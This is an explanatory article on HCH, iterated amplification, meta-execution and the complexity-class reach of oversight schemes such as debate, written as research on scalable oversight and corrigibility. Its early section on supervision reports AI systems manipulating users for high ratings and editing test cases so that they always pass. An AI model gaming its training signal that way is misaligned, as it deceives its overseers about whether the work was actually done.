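# Whether systems built from many copies of a person or a model can run any program, and what that means for safety

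## Answering questions with many copies of a person or a model

Some proposals for supervising advanced AI split a hard question among many copies of a person or a model that people already trust, have each copy work on a small part, and combine the results. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano developed the best-known version in posts and papers from 2016 on. Much of the argument about it concerns which programs such a system could run in principle. If enough copies, each doing something small and harmless, can together run any program, the system may be far more capable than the person it started from, and it may also be able to run programs that person would never have agreed to.

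### The supervision problem

Training an AI system requires a way to tell good work from bad. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) sorted tasks by where that training signal comes from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can judge whether a car drove well. But for economic policy or the design of a city's transit system, there is no scoring program, and no single person can understand enough of the problem to judge an AI system's work on it. Training on real outcomes would be very slow, since data on a new transit design would arrive ten years later.

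So engineers use a measurable proxy that usually goes along with what they want, and a system under strong training pressure finds ways to improve the proxy without doing what they want. Christiano and colleagues gave the example of user satisfaction, which an agent can raise by manipulating users into giving high ratings. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes real cases of this general kind of cheating, in which AI systems in slightly misconfigured training environments for software engineering edit the test cases so that they always pass.

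Researchers now call the problem scalable oversight. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) frames it as whether an overseer with limited resources can evaluate and steer a more capable system whose reasoning she cannot reproduce. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent may also act faster than anyone can review its work. Fairly modest tasks already raise the problem. Suppose an AI mediator reads the opinions of 1,000 people and writes one statement on behalf of the group. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), people find such a statement hard to evaluate because it might rest on opinions that the model made up.

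The proposal is to build a stronger judge out of many copies of a weaker one whom people trust. For example, one reader can't check a statement against 1,000 opinions in an afternoon, but 1,000 copies of her could each check it against one opinion, and a few more could tally the reports.

### Humans Consulting HCH

Christiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a text he first posted in January 2016, took this to its limit. Imagine a person with a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as she would answer it if she had the machine. So she can consult a copy of herself, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. He called the arrangement HCH, for Humans Consulting HCH, and offered it as the best precise definition he had of "a human's enlightened judgment", while granting that it had plenty of problems. Write H(Q, M) for the answer that a person H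 gives to a question Q when she can consult M. Then the definition is a single line:

HCH(Q) = H(Q, HCH)

A member is a copy that answers one question inside the larger system. The members working together on a question form a tree, arranged by who asked whom. Decomposition means splitting a question into smaller ones whose answers a member can combine.

In a comment on Christiano's text, Vaniver gives the example of a mathematician who cannot prove a conjecture but sees that she could if she had three lemmas, A, B and C. She puts each lemma to HCH as a separate question. The copy who receives A can't prove it either, but could with Aa, Ab and Ac, so she asks for those. The copy who receives Aa finds a proof and writes it down. Each copy returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure to whoever asked, who uses it to settle her own question or to ask new ones. This is wasteful, because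 copies in different branches may prove the same lemma thousands of times without knowing it.

Richard Kennaway, another commenter, pointed out that the copies are perfect, so if the person responds to a question by asking the machine the same question, her copy will too, and the question will be passed down forever without anyone working on it. This can be prevented if the person and all her copies answer what they can themselves and pass on only questions smaller than the ones they received. The questions must be ordered so that no chain of ever smaller questions can go on forever. A counter that travels with each question and drops by one at every level would provide such an ordering.

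Without such a rule, more than one system can fit the definition. If every member relays the question unchanged and returns whatever answer she gets, "yes" and "no" both satisfy the equation above. The commenter cousin_it raised a worse case, a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning that same answer. Christiano agreed that many different systems fit the definition when chains of questions need not end, and that someone has to rule out the bad ones.

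Kennaway also objected that, even if the recursion ends, it only gives the answer the unaided person would have reached, but sooner. That is roughly right for a person with unlimited time and paper, but nobody has those. In the finite version that cousin_it proposed, each member thinks for one day and may ask ten questions, and the tree has ten levels. It contains 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁹ members, about 1.1 billion, who together do about three million years of thinking. Christiano guessed that such a tree might get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if members could also pass around pointers, short labels for objects too large to read. He added that most people were less optimistic. One of them was cousin_it, who argued that a day isn't long enough to become fluent in calculus.

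### Amplification, distillation and the loop

Nobody can build HCH as Christiano defined it, because it requires unlimited perfect copies of a person, but engineers can replace the copies with a trained model.

Amplification means making a more capable system by letting many copies of an agent work together. In the simplest form, a person receives a question, puts a series of subquestions to a model M, and uses the answers to write a final answer. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) calls this combination of person and model Amp(M). To compare two transit designs, the person might ask about their usefulness, total costs and risks, and then weigh the answers, which takes value judgments as well as facts. Christiano and colleagues require only that the collaboration help at all. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, the model has something to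 learn from.

Amp(M) is slow because every answer takes several calls to the model and some of a person's time. Distillation means training one fast model to give the answers that the slow system would give. Engineers collect questions and Amp(M)'s answers, then train M to go directly from question to answer. This training leaves out the subquestions, so the new model may reach the same result by a quite different route, perhaps by treating the problem as a whole. People disagree about whether one model can really match the slow system, and about what that would require.

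Iterated amplification alternates the two steps. At the start M answers at random, so Amp(M) is just the person working alone, and M learns to copy her on questions she can answer unaided. Her assistants are then somewhat useful, so Amp(M) can handle questions one step harder, and M learns those. If the imitation were perfect each time, after n rounds M would answer like a tree of copies of the person, n levels deep. If each copy above the bottom level asked two subquestions, the tree would contain 2ⁿ − 1 copies, more than a million after twenty rounds, though no round involves more than one level of decomposition.

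Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems. In one, the model is given a permutation of up to 64 items, which is a rule that sends each item to some item, and has to say where an item ends up after k applications of the rule, for k up to 63. The decomposition halves k, so the question of where an item lands after 40 steps becomes two questions: where it lands after 20, and where the resulting item lands after another 20. The training process supplied true answers only for single steps. Those are enough to work out the answers for k = 2 and 3 without the model's help. Once the model has learned these, it can help with 4 to 7, then with 8 to 15, and so on up to 63.

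On all five problems, the model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 sample decompositions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. The experiments are good evidence that the loop can be stable. But a hand-written algorithm took the human's place throughout, so they provide no evidence about whether people can break up messy real questions, a limitation Christiano and colleagues stated themselves.

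The procedure resembles AlphaZero, the game-playing program that searches ahead with its current network and then trains the network to match the search results. The rules of a game determine who wins, but nothing outside this system defines a good answer. The only standard is how the person chooses her subquestions and combines the replies.

Engineers can build a finite tree with a language model at each node using ordinary methods. They can also build the training loop, though the imitation will be imperfect. In place of perfect copies, Christiano proposed substitutes such as a prediction algorithm's best guess at what a person would say after consulting that same algorithm's guesses. Such a system can't be more capable than its predictor, and he suspected it would be less capable. He also saw a tension that no engineering can remove, which is that a more guarded person makes the system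 less capable but more likely to reflect her interests.

### Corrigible members

Capable copies are no use as judges if they work against the person they serve. Christiano wanted the copies to be corrigible. His *Corrigibility* (2017) defines a corrigible agent as one that helps people find out whether they built the right system and fix their mistakes, keeps them informed, and leaves them in effective control. Accepting being shut down is one small part of that. Alex Zhu's *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, compares corrigibility to extreme caution about whether one is actually being helpful.

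Corrigibility matters more in a tree of agents than in a single assistant. If well-meaning agents delegate to one another through a hundred layers, the last one will probably have a badly distorted idea of what the person at the top wants. Christiano argued that corrigible agents repair such distortions, because even an agent that knows only roughly what its overseer wants can work out that she would like it to understand her better. Small errors would then shrink as agents build or instruct other agents. He described corrigibility as a "broad basin of attraction" around acceptable outcomes, so people would only have to get close enough for the remaining errors to be corrected.

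Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, objected that a system that seems corrigible while it is weaker than a human might develop extreme behaviour when it reconsiders the same principle at a higher level of intelligence. Christiano replied that corrigibility would shape how the agent reasons, rather than being an explicit principle for it to revisit. He conceded that corrigibility learned from training can fail on unusual inputs, like anything else a model learns, and he called his own case, which rests on intuition, "not at all formal". Zhu writes that Christiano would be far more pessimistic about his whole agenda if corrigibility turned out to be unlearnable or fragile.

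### Programs, machines and clerks

A program is a finite list of exact instructions. *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) introduced the standard mathematical model of something that follows such a list. A Turing machine works on a tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. It scans one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of conditions. For each pair of condition and symbol, a fixed table specifies what to write or erase, whether to move along the tape, and which condition to enter next. One of Turing's examples prints 0 and 1 in turn forever, on alternate squares. Its short form has three rules. If the scanned square is blank, the machine prints 0; if it holds a 0, the machine moves two squares right and prints 1; if it holds a 1, the machine moves two squares right and prints 0.

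More elaborate tables can carry out more complex computations, and Turing showed that a machine with one particular table, called a universal machine, can do the work of all the others. If someone writes a description of any machine at the start of the universal machine's tape, the universal machine will compute whatever the described machine computes. Ordinary computers are based on this idea.

Turing modeled his machine on a person doing calculations, which is what the word "computer" meant in 1936. Such a clerk looks at a few symbols, changes one, shifts her attention a little, and remembers where she is in the procedure. The Church-Turing thesis, named for Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, holds that a Turing machine can carry out every method that a person could follow by rote with pencil and paper, without insight or ingenuity. The thesis is not a theorem, and Turing thought that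 arguments for it must ultimately appeal to intuition. But every serious attempt to define a rote method exactly has led to the same class of computations, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* recounts. The thesis does not imply that a machine can solve every problem, and Turing proved that there are well-defined numbers that no Turing machine can compute.

One passage in Turing reads almost like a description of HCH. He imagines a clerk who does one step at each sitting, then goes away and forgets it. Before leaving, the clerk writes a note explaining how to do the next step and write the next note. Together, the note and the tape hold everything the computation needs, so a stranger or a copy of the clerk could do the next step instead.

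Members of a tree are in much the same position, except that they have no shared tape. The first question is whether they can still run any program by using pointers and meta-execution, Christiano's scheme for carrying out a procedure on messages that each member sees only in part. The second is whether that ability would be dangerous, since some programs do harm and a member who sees one step may not recognise which program she is helping to run. The third is whether such a system is worth building when other ways of training a capable model take fewer resources.

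## How a tree of members runs a program

Members of a tree have no shared tape, so the simplest way for them to run a Turing machine is to write the whole tape into every question. A member receives the machine's state and tape, applies one rule, and passes the new state and tape to the next member. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a 2020 post about what systems of this kind could solve in principle, relies on this construction.

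### Writing the whole tape into the question

Suppose the machine adds one to a binary number. It starts on the rightmost digit, in a state named "carry", and has three rules:

- If the scanned square holds a 1, write 0, move one square left and stay in "carry".
- If it holds a 0, write 1 and stop.
- If it is blank, write 1 and stop.

Children learn to carry the same way, with ten digits instead of two. Given 1011 (eleven), the machine takes three steps and leaves 1100 (twelve).

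Now someone asks the tree to add one to 1011. The member at the top does no arithmetic. She sets up the machine and asks a copy of herself what the tape will hold when it stops. Three copies do the work, and these are the questions they receive:

1. "State: carry. Scanned square: 1. To its left: 101. To its right: nothing. What will the tape hold when the machine stops?" This member writes 0, moves left and puts the second question to another copy.
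2. "State: carry. Scanned square: 1. To its left: 10. To its right: 0. What will the tape hold when the machine stops?" She also writes 0, moves left and asks the third question.
3. "State: carry. Scanned square: 0. To its left: 1. To its right: 00. What will the tape hold when the machine stops?" She writes 1, sees that the machine has stopped, and replies "1100".

Each member hands that reply back to whoever asked her, until it reaches the top.

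The method works for any machine that eventually stops. If the machine is one step from stopping, the member only has to apply one rule. If it is two steps from stopping, the member applies one rule and relies on a copy whose machine is one step from stopping. The same reasoning extends to any number of steps. If the machine never stops, the chain of questions never ends.

Members who can reliably follow the table of Turing's universal machine can run any program that a computer can, as long as the tape stays short.

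That last condition is a serious limit, because each member has to read and copy the entire tape, though she changes at most one symbol. If she can handle ten pages of text, the tape can't be longer than ten pages. The number of steps is much less of an obstacle, because every step gets a new member, but the copying is wasteful. With a tape of a thousand symbols and a run of a million steps, members copy a billion symbols to change at most a million.

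Weak HCH is a system in which members exchange only plain text of limited length. They can get around part of the reading limit by not passing the tape to each other at all. In *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, a follow-up to the 2020 post, members instead ask what one square held at one step, and answer from a few similar questions about the step before. Each member reads at most a few symbols of tape, and even the number of the trillionth step is only 13 digits long. But this method takes a huge number of questions. Each question leads to three more about the previous step, so without stored answers the tree more than doubles with every step it goes back.

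### Passing pointers instead of text

Programmers commonly pass a label that gives a large object's location instead of moving the object itself. In a tree, the label is a pointer, which a member can open to see the object or pass on unopened.

With pointers, the tape becomes a linked list, a chain of entries in which each holds one symbol and a pointer to the next entry. It is convenient to use two such lists, one running left from the scanned square and one running right. On the same sum, the member who takes the first step now sees this:

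"State: carry. Scanned square: 1. To its left: [red]. To its right: [blue]."

Her rule is to write 0 and move left, so she needs to know what the next square to the left holds. She opens [red] and finds "1, then [green]". That is the new scanned square, and everything further left is behind [green], which she leaves closed. To the right there is now a 0 in front of whatever was there before. She asks the next member:

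"State: carry. Scanned square: 1. To its left: [green]. To its right: (0, then [blue])."

The system stores the part in parentheses as a separate message and shows the next member only a pointer to it, say [grey]. That member opens [green], finds "0, then [pink]", and passes on a question with 0 in the scanned square, [pink] to the left, and a 0 followed by [grey] to the right. The third member writes 1 and stops. She replies with a message made of pointers, and anyone who opens them all will read 1100.

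Each of these members changed one square and opened at most one pointer, and would have done the same if the number had been a billion digits long. The tape can therefore grow without limit while each member's work stays the same size. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* uses this to extend its result to every Turing machine that always stops.

Strong HCH is HCH with pointers in its messages. In Christiano's version, the pointers can refer to other members as well as to text, so a member can hold a conversation with a copy or introduce one copy to another. He later used plain "HCH" for the strong version while most other people still meant the weak one, so the term may mean either in older discussions.

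A member only has to supply the table of rules, which can be quite short for a universal machine. Ordinary software stores the messages and opens the pointers, and it must do so faithfully, because a pointer that leads to the wrong text would ruin the computation. Almost any patient person with enough storage could therefore run any program.

### Iteration, recursion and pointers

The adding machine doesn't need a tree, because each member asked just one question and so the members formed a line. In *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, Ought, a research organisation that studied how to divide thinking among many people, imagined workers who each have 15 minutes and looked separately at what the group gains from each way of connecting them.

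One way is iteration. The organisers call n workers in sequence, and each sees the task, the number of calls left and the previous worker's partial answer. For three workers, with x for the task and H for a worker, Ought writes this as

f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

where the innermost worker goes first and starts from an empty answer. This is close to Turing's clerk, who leaves a note for whoever takes the next sitting.

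Recursion lets each worker ask other workers questions before she answers, up to a total limit. HCH is recursion without that limit. For example, a worker who has to multiply 351 by 5,019 can ask one copy for 300 × 5,019 and another for 51 × 5,019, then add the results.

Neither arrangement can sort a list of a million items if workers have to pass everything as text, because the first worker couldn't receive the whole list in 15 minutes. Pointers remove that obstacle, and Ought concludes that pointers combined with either iteration or recursion are enough to run any program. It sketches two ways to do this. Each worker can take one step of a universal Turing machine, as above, or the workers can act as an interpreter for Scheme, a small programming language. In the interpreter, a worker looks at one expression, decides what kind it is, and asks other workers for the values of its parts.

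So the members could run any program without branching, but branching lets many of them work at once and suits the way people usually break up a problem.

Leaving pointers closed also saves work. Before they open any pointers, the members who take the first and second steps of the addition see the same state, the same scanned symbol and two closed pointers, with only the labels different. Ought points out that software can store a decision made without opening a pointer and reuse it whatever the pointer leads to, so one member's decision could serve for thousands of steps.

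### Meta-execution

A Turing machine shows what is possible, but it is an impractical way to think. Christiano's meta-execution is a more usable scheme. The aim is to combine many copies of an agent that competently pursues some values into a more powerful and robust agent with the same values. The copies carry out the process of making a decision by repeatedly answering the question of what should happen next, and no single copy makes the overall decision.

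Everything in the scheme is a message, which consists of text together with pointers to other messages or to agents. A whole book can be a message whose text is one line long, with pointers to the chapters. When the larger agent has to act, the system writes a message such as "what should an agent in state [red] do after receiving input [blue]?" and shows it to a fresh member. She sees that sentence and the two labels, and nothing else. She then has four operations:

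- **Look.** She opens a pointer and sees the message behind it, which may contain more pointers.
- **Spawn an agent.** She gets a pointer to a new copy who has not seen anything yet.
- **Send a message.** She writes to an agent, including any pointers she likes, and sees the reply.
- **Reply.** She answers whoever asked her, which ends her part.

Finding the smallest item in a list takes all four actions. Suppose a member receives "What is the smallest element of [purple], according to [blue]?", where [blue] is an agent who can compare any two items. She looks at [purple] and sees "the list with first element [green] and remaining elements [white]". She spawns a copy and asks it the same question about [white]. The copy replies "[orange]". She then asks [blue] which of [green] and [orange] is larger, hears that [green] is, and replies "[orange]". The copy found its answer the same way, using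 a list one item shorter, and so on down to a list with one element, which needs no comparison. The member never learns what the items are. They could be numbers, cities or legal arguments, as long as [blue] can compare them.

Nothing in the scheme changes once it exists. If a member asks for a sorted version of [purple], she gets a pointer to a new list, and [purple] still points to the old one. Likewise, when a member asks agent A a question, she gets back the answer and a pointer to a new agent, A′, who remembers the exchange. The original A still exists, with no memory of the exchange, so she can ask A′ a follow-up or go back to A with a different question.

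Software can save a copy of a model's state and resume from it when an answer arrives, but this is impossible with people. With human workers, Ought's substitute is to have one worker handle a task up to her first question and a different worker read the notes and continue when the answer arrives. Anything the first worker didn't write down is lost, which Ought thought acceptable if workers can leave notes. Switching workers also removes the problem of how to time a worker who spends most of her 15 minutes waiting for replies.

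Christiano used budgets to ensure that every computation ends. The first member starts with a fixed allowance, perhaps 10⁹ operations. Looking at something or sending a message uses one operation. With each message, she must also hand over part of her allowance. The recipient can spend it on finding an answer and may return whatever is left. For example, a member with 1,000 operations who opens one pointer and sends one question along with 900 operations has 98 left. If the reply comes back with 860 unused, she has 958. A member who runs out must reply immediately, though her reply can be an error message explaining what went wrong and asking for more. The budget therefore limits the size of the whole tree as well as its depth.

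At the end, the system has a message that describes what to do, but the message may consist only of pointers. Software needs a string of characters to act on, so it sends members a series of narrower questions. It starts with what string the agent should output, then what the string's first character is and what remains without it, then what that character's ASCII code is (the number that represents it in a computer). The last questions are whether that number is zero and whether it is even. A capital H has the code 72, and the software needs 15 yes-or-no answers to identify it if it keeps halving the number, rounding down, and repeating these last two questions. If a member replies to one of them with anything other than "yes" or "no", the software sends the question again.

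The software then requests the state the agent should end up in. The answer is a message that needs no such conversion, and the system stores it unchanged for the next time the agent has to act. This lets the larger agent have a memory and deal with a changing world, though each member exists for only one small task.

Christiano wrote a working implementation that expresses the whole scheme as Meta(HCH(A, n)). HCH(A, n) is a tree of copies of the agent A with a budget of n operations. Meta adds a layer of indirection, so the tree works out what an agent should do with an input instead of letting one member respond to it directly. Ought describes how this indirection can extend to the input itself, which may arrive as one pointer to its first word and another to the rest, with each word made of pointers to letters. A member can then direct work on a question she has not read. Christiano also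 hoped this would protect members from harmful inputs.

### Why nothing is ever overwritten

Meta-execution closely resembles Lisp, a family of programming languages, used in a purely functional style, where a function takes some values and returns a new one without changing anything else. Many other designs could also run any program. For example, members could rewrite parts of a shared board, which would be closer to Turing's tape. Christiano acknowledged that a huge range of designs seem equally good at first, but he thought few would still look attractive to someone who wanted the whole system to keep its members' values.

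His reason was that a member needs to know what counts as doing her job well. If she can alter a shared record, that depends on what everyone else expects of it. Another member may be relying on an entry to stay the same, or waiting for somebody to update it, and those expectations differ from one program to the next. The designers would have to build all of them into the agent from the start. When nothing can change, a member only has to decide which reply would be accurate and helpful to the person who asked. Ought gives the same reason for its functional design. It is unclear what good behaviour would be when a change can affect work in a distant part of the tree without passing through the member who asked for it.

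I think of this as the right trade for a system whose purpose is safety, but it has a cost.

Once a member has replied, nobody can change her answer. Ought therefore also considered trees in which any piece of work can be edited later, and each edit marks everything that depends on it as out of date. This makes mistakes easier to repair, but someone has to decide which piece to revise next, and Ought had no settled way to divide a budget among pieces that are never finished.

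### Programs that call on human judgement

An ordinary computer can do everything described so far billions of times faster. A tree becomes interesting when a program includes a step that nobody knows how to write as code, such as deciding which of two essays makes the better case.

Merge sort, a standard method for putting a list in order, shows how this works. It splits the list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and merges them by repeatedly comparing the items at the front and taking the better one. Suppose the member at the top receives pointers to eight essays. She sends four to each of two copies, who each split their four into two pairs. At the bottom, a member opens and reads two essays and says which is better.

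Merging two lists takes at most one comparison fewer than the number of items in them. With eight essays, the four merges of single essays take 4 comparisons, the two merges of pairs take at most 3 each, and the final merge of two fours takes at most 7. The total is at most 17, while comparing every essay with every other would take 28. Separate merges can run at the same time, so the whole sort takes no longer than 11 comparisons in a row. If each essay has 2,000 words, no member reads more than 4,000, and members who only split and merge lists read no essays. When two essays are too long for one member to read, another tree of members can compare them, with some comparing single arguments and others weighing the results.

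However, human preferences can be circular, unlike comparisons of numbers. A person may prefer the first essay to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Merge sort will still produce a ranking, and because it skips many pairs, the members may never discover the conflict.

People wrote programs of this sort before anyone proposed them for AI safety. Little (2011), in *Programming with Human Computation*, treated a request to a person as an instruction in a program, a "human procedure call". His toolkit, TurKit, sent the requests to Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small paid tasks. One short script asks workers for five things to see in New York City, then sorts the suggestions using an ordinary sorting function, with workers voting on each comparison. In another case, some workers guessed at the words in a passage of nearly illegible handwriting and others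 voted on the guesses. They got about 90% of the words right. Little also mentions an earlier example, the Mathematical Tables Project, which began in 1938 and for ten years organised human computers to carry out large calculations in small pieces.

Several of his solutions resemble parts of meta-execution. Programs can't do much with open-ended answers, so he had other workers rate them or choose between them, which gave the program a number or a yes or no. He also stored every worker's answer, so that after a crash he could rerun the script from the beginning without paying or waiting for the same work twice.

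Little's experiments also give some evidence about iteration with real people. He had six workers describe each of thirty images, either building on the previous description or starting afresh. After six rounds, the descriptions written in sequence averaged 7.9 out of 10, against 7.4 for the best of the independent ones. But when workers deciphered blurry text, they were reluctant to change earlier guesses, and a sequence could get stuck on a wrong reading that independent workers avoided. The gain in the description task was modest, and both tasks took only a few minutes and were far smaller than designing a transit system.

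Little's workers did not have to choose the algorithm, because he wrote the script in advance and an ordinary computer ran it. In meta-execution, the members decide each step as they reach it. To sort eight essays in 17 comparisons, some of them have to think of merge sort.

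## Which problems such a system could solve in principle

If the members do think of the right program, the problems they can solve depend on how long it runs and how much memory it needs. Computer scientists sort problems by the time and memory they require, and in 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger used their categories to compare ways of supervising advanced AI. In theory, members who exchange only plain text can solve problems that would keep an ordinary computer busy for longer than the age of the universe, and pointers remove the limits on time and memory. But no real system will meet the assumptions behind these results, and people disagree about how much the results mean without them.

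### Five classes of problem

A complexity class is a set of yes-or-no problems that programs can solve within some limit on time or memory. The limit grows with n, the length of the question, because longer questions usually take more work. A polynomial limit is a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. An exponential limit is 2 raised to a fixed power of n, such as 2ⁿ. For a question of 100 symbols, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ is a 31-digit number.

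Hubinger's results involve five classes:

- P: a program can find the answer in polynomial time.
- PSPACE: a program can find the answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXP: a program can find the answer in exponential time.
- NEXP: whenever the answer is yes, there is a proof of it that a program can check in exponential time.
- R: some program always stops and gives the right answer, with no limit on time or memory.

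Checking whether a name appears on a list is in P. PSPACE includes many games with a limited number of moves. The first player can force a win if she has a move such that, for every reply, she has another move, and so on until she wins. There are exponentially many lines of play, but a program can check them one at a time, storing only the current one. Some well-defined problems are outside R, such as determining whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

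Each class contains the one before it. Mathematicians have proved that EXP contains problems outside P. Most suspect the same of PSPACE, but nobody has proved it, and such suspicions can be wrong. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) mentions results discovered by AI, still under review, that would, if correct, refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponential time.

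### What counts as solving a problem

Hubinger's post, *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, starts from three assumptions. First, the person can solve exactly the problems in P. Second, training is perfect, so the model M is as powerful as it needs to be and gives the best possible answer, by the standard of the training, to every question. Third, the person can consult M freely during training, and she spends only the time it takes to write each question and read the reply, however much work M has to do.

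A scheme "accesses" a class if, for every problem in the class, the person has a polynomial-time strategy under which any perfectly trained M always answers correctly. She doesn't have to be able to check the answers, but she does have to know that the training was perfect. This condition matters in debate, where two models defend opposing answers before a human judge. Its inventors noted that, without perfect play, debate only reaches NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs short enough for a polynomial-time judge to check.

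If amplification trains a model M perfectly, then M(q) = H(q, M) for every question q, where H(q, M) is the answer the person would give if she could consult M. The same equation defines HCH, so a strategy that works for a tree also works for a model that imitates the tree perfectly.

With the corrections that Hubinger made in a follow-up post, the results are:

| Scheme | Class | Source of its reach |
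|---|---|---|
| Imitating one person | P | The person's own ability |
| Debate | PSPACE | Each model looks for flaws in the other's case |
| Weak HCH | EXP | Members ask about one square of the tape at one step |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | A debater can question separate copies of its opponent |
| Strong HCH | R | Pointers remove the limit on the length of the tape |

Hubinger presented these results as lower bounds, so a scheme may be able to solve harder problems than the table shows. He was reasonably confident in his proofs, but wrote that he was not a complexity theorist and suspected that many of the proofs were uglier than necessary.

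Debate can in principle solve any problem in PSPACE because every such problem can be rewritten as a game like the one above. One model picks the first player's moves, the other picks the replies, and the judge only has to look at the final position. If both play perfectly, the model with the true claim wins, even though the judge sees only one of exponentially many possible lines of play.

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the research at OpenAI in late 2019 that produced the cross-examination idea. Suppose a short program describes a map with exponentially many countries, and a debater claims that three colours are enough to give neighbouring countries different colours. Nobody could read the whole colouring, but the opponent can ask one copy of the debater for the colour of one country and a second copy, which has not seen the first answer, for the colour of its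 neighbour. If both copies answer "red", the claim has failed. To be safe from such questions, the debater needs a valid colouring of the whole map.

Hubinger also considered schemes in which the person scores the model's answers instead of writing answers for it to copy. These schemes reach EXP too, because the person can work out her own answer with the model's help and score the model's answer by how close it is to hers, which again trains the model to imitate her.

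### Asking about one square at one step

Hubinger's first version of the list had weak HCH at PSPACE, because members passed the whole tape along and could only handle a tape of polynomial length. A machine that runs for exponential time can fill an exponentially long tape. To get around this, members ask two kinds of question, in which the "head" means the square that the machine is scanning:

- State question: "What state was the machine in at step i, and what symbol was it scanning?"
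- Cell question: "What symbol was j places from the head at step i?"

In the earlier example, suppose the adding machine starts on 1011 and a member has to give its state at step 2. She asks three copies about step 1. The first replies that the machine was in "carry" and scanning a 1. The second reports a 0 one place to the left, and the third reports a 0 one place to the right. A machine in "carry" that scans a 1 writes 0 and moves left, so at step 2 it is scanning the 0 that was on its left. She replies "carry, scanning 0".

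Another member has to say what was two places to the right of the head at step 2. She asks for the state at step 1 and learns from it that the machine then moved left. Two places to the right of the head's new position is one place to the right of its old position, so she asks what was there at step 1, hears "0", and gives that as her answer.

The member at the top works out a step by which the machine must have stopped, and asks for its state at that step. Even a huge step number fits easily into a message. If the machine stopped earlier, its state is treated as unchanged from then on. Each question leads only to questions about the previous step, until the members reach step 0 and can read the answer off the original input.

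The number of questions is another matter. Let S(i) be the number of questions that a state question about step i sets off, including itself, and C(i) the same for a cell question. A state question needs one state question and two cell questions about the previous step. A cell question needs at most one of each:

S(i) = 1 + S(i − 1) + 2C(i − 1)

C(i) = 1 + S(i − 1) + C(i − 1)

At step 0 both are 1. For a state question, the total is then 4 after one step, 11 after two and 28 after three. After ten steps it can reach 13,859, and every further step multiplies it by about 2.4.

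Almost all of these questions are repeats. When members have gone back k steps, they can ask only about the head's own square or the k squares on either side of it, so there are 2k + 1 possible questions. For ten steps the total is 1 + 3 + 5 + … + 21 = 121. An actual run needs at most 76 of them, because the head can't move both left and right in the same step.

Software that stores each answer and reuses it therefore greatly reduces the number of questions. For 100 steps, the members might have to answer about 4 × 10³⁸ questions without storage, and at most 10,201 with it. But storage doesn't make the hardest problems in EXP practical. The number of different questions can still grow with the square of the number of steps, so a machine that runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps might require around 2²⁰⁰ questions. Running the machine directly would take far less computation. The theorem is about a model that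 somehow gives all the right answers at once.

### Perfect play and the machines people can build

One commenter on Hubinger's post argued that this undermines the case for the safety of such schemes:

1. Nobody can build a physical machine that solves problems outside P.
2. With perfect training, HCH, debate and similar schemes would solve problems outside P.
3. So nobody can build a machine that behaves as these schemes would with perfect training.
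4. Existing arguments for the safety of these schemes are about how they would behave with perfect training.
5. So those arguments don't establish the safety of anything that people could build this way.

The second premise depends on an unproved assumption for debate, that PSPACE contains problems outside P, but not for HCH, because EXP is known to contain such problems.

The first premise is false if taken literally. Another commenter pointed out that an ordinary computer can run programs for problems outside P, but that these programs take hopelessly long on large inputs. The objector answered that by "can" he meant "can in practice".

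Rohin Shah, summarising the post for the Alignment Newsletter, had a different complaint. He took "polynomial time" as a stand-in for whatever a human can do. The first premise then becomes the claim that nobody can build a machine that solves problems humans can't solve, which is much less plausible. The literal reading also has the strange consequence that no machine can solve a problem humans can't, if humans can solve everything in P and machines can solve nothing outside it.

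Shah thought the literal picture of the human was wrong anyway. He could solve any logic puzzle of a certain kind if it had fewer than ten clauses, although such puzzles are very hard in general. But he couldn't multiply a trillion numbers together, even though that problem is in P. Complexity classes describe how the resources needed to answer questions grow as the questions get longer, while a person has limited time and attention.

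It is still unclear what the theorems imply about imperfect models. Shah replied that trained models won't be optimal, but that it is useful to know what would happen if they were. He similarly trusts a reinforcement learning algorithm more if someone has proved that it would reach the best behaviour under ideal conditions. Hubinger agreed with the objector that arguments about perfect play don't necessarily carry over to real models. He didn't think this was necessarily bad for the schemes, since it only means that researchers have to find guarantees that also hold for imperfect models. He described his theorems as something like analogies for comparing how powerful the proposals are in theory.

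The objector seems right about the safety arguments. A theorem about a model that never errs gives no information about a model that errs on one question in a thousand. The schemes may still be safe, but someone has to argue for their safety in another way.

Shah also found some of the theorems more informative than others. The proofs for HCH have members simulate a Turing machine, and he didn't expect any of these schemes to work like that in practice. In the proof for debate, the debaters narrow a disagreement until a judge can settle it, which is close to the reason people give for expecting debate to reward honesty. By this standard, the R in the bottom row of the table is weaker evidence for strong HCH than PSPACE is for debate, even though R is a much larger class.

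### When perfect training leaves the answer open

For some questions, even perfect training doesn't determine what the model will answer. One example involves a machine with two states, A and B, on a blank tape. In A, it moves right and enters B. In B, it moves left and enters A, so it goes back and forth forever.

Suppose someone asks whether this machine will eventually accept its input. The member who starts from A asks a copy about B, and that copy asks about A. As with members who relay a question unchanged, the equation M(q) = H(q, M) holds if both answers are "yes" and also if both are "no". Each of these sets of answers is called a fixed point, and training a model to imitate the person does not favour one over the other.

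Hubinger's proofs avoid the problem because they cover only machines that always stop. The chain of questions then ends with a member who can see the result herself, so everyone above her has only one consistent answer. But someone has to know beforehand that the machine will stop, and no general test for that exists.
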